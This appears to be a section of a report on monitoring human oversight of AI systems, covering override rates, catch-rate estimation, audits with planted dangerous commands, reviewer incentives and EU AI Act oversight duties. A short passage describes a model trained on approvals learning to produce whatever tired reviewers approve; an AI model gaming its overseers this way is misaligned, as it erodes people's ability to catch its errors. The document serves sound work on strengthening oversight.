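An audit measures an overseer's catch rate for one period. A new model version, a redesigned screen or a run of long shifts can soon make that figure wrong, so an organisation that relies on human oversight has to keep re-estimating it. The easiest number to watch is the override rate, which the organisation can calculate from the log every day, but the same change in that rate can mean opposite things.

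### When overrides fall after an update

Suppose overseers override 6% of an AI's outputs, and an audit has found that they catch 80% of its errors and wrongly override 1% of its correct outputs. If e is the AI's error rate, then 0.06 = 0.8e + 0.01(1 − e), which gives e = 0.05/0.79 ≈ 6.3%. The supplier then updates the model, and the override rate falls to 3%.

If the overseers are as good as before, 0.03 = 0.8e + 0.01(1 − e), so e = 0.02/0.79 = 2.5%, and the AI has improved a great deal. If the AI still errs on 6.3% of cases, correct overrides make up only 3% − 0.94% = 2.06% of all cases, and the catch rate has dropped to 2.06/6.33 = 33%.

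The update may also have changed which errors the AI makes. Suppose four fifths of the old errors were obvious and the rest were subtle, and that overseers catch 95% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones. An update that removed only obvious errors could also bring overrides down to 3%. The catch rate would then fall to 65%, although nobody was working less carefully.

| | Before the update | AI improved evenly | Overseers catch less | AI lost only obvious errors |
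|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 6% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| AI error rate | 6.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 80% | 33% | 65% |
| Share of overrides that are right | 84% | 68% | 69% | 68% |
| Errors among accepted outputs | 1.3% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Final error rate | 2.2% | 1.5% | 5.2% | 2.1% |

Reviewing the overrides would not help here, because about 68% of them are right in all three cases. Reviewing accepted outputs would distinguish the good outcome from the bad one. In a random sample of 200, a panel would expect to find 1 error if the AI improved evenly and 9 if the overseers now catch less. An alarm set at 4 or more errors would be wrong about 2% of the time in either case.

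A sample of 200 can't distinguish 0.5% from 1.1%, so it won't show whether the remaining errors are harder to spot. Planted errors can help. If overseers catch the same share of similar planted errors as before the update, their attention probably hasn't declined, and a lower catch rate on real errors suggests that the errors have changed.

The organisation could have resolved much of the ambiguity before the update went live by running both versions on the same 500 verified cases. The old version would make about 32 errors, and the new one would make about 13 if it had improved evenly or about 32 if it had not improved. The comparison works only if the test cases resemble the live ones and the supplier has not trained the new version on them.

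The final error rate can also rise while the override rate stays steady. If the AI's error rate rose from 6.3% to 10% while the catch rate fell from 80% to 51%, overrides would stay at 6% but the final error rate would climb from 2.2% to 5.8%. A monitor therefore needs some verification on a fixed schedule, even when nothing in the log has changed.

### What to record and how often to estimate

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, where someone corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, where someone watches aggregate data over days or weeks and changes the system or the working conditions. Monitoring overseers is systemic oversight, and it requires more data fields than most override logs have.

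Each row should hold the AI's version, output and stated confidence, and what the overseer could see when she decided. It should also hold her first verdict if the system asked for one, her final decision, the time she took and how far into the session the decision came. Position in the session matters because the Claude Code testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. In its audit guidance, *Human review*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also expects organisations to log what a reviewer considered in reaching a final decision. A short reason code, such as "missing context", would make a new kind of AI error easier to notice.

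Two further columns, which are easy to forget, record how the case reached this overseer and the probability that the system would pick it for verification. Without that probability, nobody can later weight the verified cases to represent the whole log. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a content-safety system that uses such probabilities. Each day it draws a random sample of what users viewed, favouring widely seen and risky content, and corrects for this when it estimates how much of what users saw broke the rules. The same sample is used for many breakdowns on a dashboard, each with a confidence interval. A language model labels the sample, and the team checks its labels against verified answers. The system measures users' exposure to harmful content, not the accuracy of human reviewers, but an override monitor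 could use the same sampling design.

An analyst can recompute override rates daily, but estimating a catch rate takes far longer. Suppose a panel checks 50 accepted outputs a week, of which 1% are wrong. In about 60% of weeks it would find no errors, and the catch rate would appear to be 100%. At this pace, it takes roughly three months to tell a 1% error rate among accepted outputs from a 3% rate. A rolling three-month estimate is therefore reasonable in quiet periods. After a change of model, interface or policy, the organisation should start a new estimate, because the old cases come from a different arrangement. It can make time for a burst of 200 checks at that point by doing fewer in the quiet months.

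The override rate needs alarm limits wide enough that chance alone rarely triggers them. With 2,000 decisions a week and a true rate of 6%, the weekly rate has a standard error of 0.53 percentage points and should nearly always lie between 4.4% and 7.6%. A fall to 3% would stand out in the first week. Real weekly rates vary more than this because a single news event can fill the queue with similar posts, so it is safer to base the limits on the spread of past weekly rates than on the calculated standard error.

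### Overseers with few cases

Most individual catch rates are too uncertain to rank. Suppose 40 reviewers all have a true catch rate of 80%, and each faces 20 planted errors. By luck alone, we would expect about three to score 95% or more, and there is a 73% chance that at least one would score 60% or less. In a ranking, these reviewers would wrongly appear to be the team's best and worst.

The hierarchical model described earlier reduces the problem by pulling each estimate towards the team's average. If that average is 80% and counts as 20 cases, a reviewer who caught 12 of 20 gets an estimate of (16 + 12)/(20 + 20) = 70%, with an interval from about 55% to 83%. The interval includes the team's 80%, so she should get more planted cases before anyone draws a conclusion. Whether she meets the organisation's minimum matters more than her rank. If the minimum is 60%, the chance that she falls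 below it is about 9%.

Some logs contain too little data to estimate each reviewer's reliability. If an organisation checks 530 accepted outputs across 40 reviewers, it checks about 13 per reviewer, and most reviewers would have no verified misses. It should then publish a figure for the team, or for groups that share a shift, language or queue.

The display should show how little data the estimate rests on. Suppose 9 of 200 accepted outputs turn out wrong after the update, and 69% of the overrides are right. The estimated catch rate is 32%, and sampling error in the accepted outputs alone gives it a range of about 20% to 50%. "32% (20% to 50%), from 9 errors in 200 checks" gives a manager much more information than a red light or 32% alone. If the estimate comes from a latent class model, the display should also have a separate range showing how the estimate varies across plausible correlations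 between errors. More cases will shrink the sampling error but not this second range.

### When to start a review

A monitor is more useful if the organisation decides beforehand how it will respond to each result. It should run extra checks if the override rate goes above or below its limits, or if the catch rate on planted errors clearly falls. It should also run them for every new AI version, whatever the override rate. None of these means that oversight has failed, and the first response should be to verify outputs that the overseers accepted.

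Stronger action should depend on how many errors reach people. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so the final error rate matters more than the catch rate. In the table above, the catch rate falls to 65% when only the AI's obvious errors become rarer, but slightly fewer errors get through. Retraining the overseers might still be worthwhile in that case, but pausing the system would make no sense. If the final error rate has reached 5.2%, a pause may be justified, especially where errors are hard to reverse. When the possible harm is grave, it is sensible to act once the upper end of the interval crosses the limit, because waiting for certainty lets more errors through.

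### What organisations have measured so far

By 2020, Facebook had run a full rater-reliability model in production. *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes the model, CLARA, a Bayesian relative of the Dawid-Skene model. CLARA estimated the prevalence of each label, the true label of each item and a confusion matrix for each reviewer, and it could treat a machine-learning score as an "artificial reviewer". Facebook used it to request another review only when the model's confidence in the current answer was too low, which saved up to 20% of reviews compared with majority voting.

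CLARA did estimate reviewers' accuracy, but the 20% figure refers to cost, and the published curve relating accuracy to cost used simulated truth and simulated mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues also observed that human mistakes often correlate with task difficulty, which breaks conditional independence. Theodon, a later Meta model described in *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty*, lets both prevalence and each labeller's accuracy vary with the context of the item. This accounts for differences in difficulty that the recorded features capture, but not for a blind spot that all the labellers share. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* presents *rater*, a free package for the statistical language R that analysts can use to fit the simpler models to their own data.

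Developers of AI agents have mostly published counts of behaviour. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

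That may be right, but the counts don't show whether people intervened at the right moments. Someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt, so interruptions should rise once approvals stop. Many interruptions also had little to do with errors. Claude classified 32% as supplying missing context or corrections, 17% as responses to Claude being slow or doing too much, and 7% as cases where the user already had enough help to go on alone.

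The same study reports that interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Given the higher success rate, improvement in the AI probably explains at least part of the fall. But the success rate doesn't show what share of the remaining errors the staff caught.

Anthropic's later test with planted commands did measure a catch rate, the 13.6% reported earlier, and it also allows a comparison of human and automated errors. Anthropic ran its automated check on the same 1,053 dangerous commands:

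| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. People refused only 6 of the 116 it allowed, or 5%, so having a person review everything the check let through would have raised the total blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The correlation between people's correctness and the check's is only about 0.09, so the 5% is low mostly because people approve nearly everything, and less because they and the check find the same commands hard. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked every command would score 100%. A fair comparison also requires the false override rates of both people and the check.

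Attention seems to depend heavily on what people are reviewing. The same users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of the plans Claude presents. Plans may deserve rejection more often, so these figures, too, measure behaviour rather than attention. But a monitor that averaged the two kinds of decision would hide the difference.

In medicine, the study of drug and kidney alerts estimated the share of overrides that were right, but not a catch rate. In public administration, the study of Allegheny County's faulty child-welfare scores came closer to a catch rate by measuring how often staff overrode flags the tool had raised by mistake. This covers only one kind of error, and errors are judged against the tool's intended score, not against what was best for the child.

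Regulators have so far looked mainly at procedure. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that in March 2026 the ICO published findings from its engagement with more than 30 employers about automated recruitment. Many employers described their tools as decision support, but the ICO's evidence suggested that people were often not meaningfully involved, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. The ICO could judge how people took part without estimating how often they were right.

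The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who weighs up a successful candidate's score, profile and responses, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low score. An override log would record both decisions as acceptances of the AI's output. Separate figures for positive and negative outputs, and a record of which documents the manager opened, would help to show the difference in how carefully the manager reviewed each candidate.

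### Using the estimates without spoiling them

Reliability estimates are most useful for deciding where more checking would catch the most errors. If 4.4% of accepted outputs are wrong in one queue and 0.5% in another, a second review of 1,000 accepted outputs from each could catch up to about 44 errors in the first queue and 5 in the second. An organisation can also route posts in a dialect to reviewers who catch more errors in that dialect, or train a team on the kinds of error it misses. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training people to recognise signs of fatigue and rotating them between tasks to protect their attention.

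Routing makes comparisons between overseers unfair, so the system should keep assigning a share of cases at random. A system that routes by agreement, like CLARA, requests extra reviews when its confidence is low. It can miss mistakes that raters share, because their agreement produces high confidence, so some unanimous cases also need checking.

Using the estimates to decide pay and promotion is more dangerous. An overseer who earns a bonus for agreeing with the AI can get the full bonus by accepting everything, which makes her catch rate zero. Replacing raw agreement with a latent class estimate doesn't remove the incentive, because copying the AI inflates that estimate too, as the earlier example showed.

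A target for overrides is no better. Suppose an AI is wrong on 6.3% of cases and management expects each overseer to override 6%. An overseer who overrides a random 6% meets the target, but the final error rate rises to 11.6%, nearly double what it would be with no overseer.

Even a bonus for true accuracy can discourage checking when the AI is good. With an AI error rate of 2.5%, an overseer who accepts everything is right 97.5% of the time. An overseer who catches 80% of the errors but wrongly overrides 3% of the correct outputs is right only 96.6% of the time. But if a missed error does ten times the harm of a false override, the second overseer reduces the harm by more than two thirds. A score has to weight the two kinds of mistake by their consequences to avoid rewarding overseers who don't check.

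The ICO recognised part of this problem. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) reports the ICO's view that reviewers must have the authority to override the AI and be confident that they won't be penalised for it. The ICO also wanted risk reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The condition about genuine assessment is important because routine agreement with an excellent AI may be correct.

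Bad oversight can also affect the AI. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces degraded oversight. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of quality during training, a model can learn to produce whatever tired reviewers approve. Overrides would then fall with each version, and the log would appear to show steady improvement. Training only on verified labels, or at least excluding approvals from periods with a low catch rate, would weaken the loop.

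### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is the main law that makes human oversight of this kind a duty, but the relevant articles do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets these dates for Articles 14 and 26:

| High-risk systems | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
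| Systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

Article 14 concerns the design of the system. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively" while it is in use. The system must come to the deployer, the organisation using it, in a form that enables overseers to:

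- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Storing two people's verdicts separately would give an analyst three raters, counting the AI. But the rule covers only matches the AI proposes, and it doesn't require either person to judge without seeing the AI's answer.

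According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", and must monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities and suspend its use. They must keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, as far as they control them. Those logs may not include the overseer's decisions, and six months may be too short to compare catch rates before and after an update. An organisation that wants a working monitor will often have to record more and, if data protection law allows, keep the records longer.

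Neither article sets a minimum override rate or catch rate. A count of overrides shows that people had the power to override and used it, but does not by itself show that oversight is effective. The overseers in the update example override 3% of outputs whether they catch 80% of the AI's errors or 33%. A log with no overrides doesn't prove a breach, because the AI may have made no errors in that period.

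Bauer (2026) similarly argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that Article 14 requires a capability, but a regulator can observe only that someone assigned and trained an overseer. That is poor evidence that the overseer would notice an error. In the knee-scan experiment Bauer cites, automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance, although they made far fewer errors than they did without it.

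Having a person in the process also doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft guidelines as saying that human involvement "has no effect" on the classification.

An override count would be much weaker evidence of effective oversight than verified samples of accepted outputs, catch rates on planted errors and records of what the organisation did when those results worsened. It is still undecided how good the results must be, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining clear standards for "effective" oversight as an unsolved challenge. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and these could provide such a standard before the first deadline.
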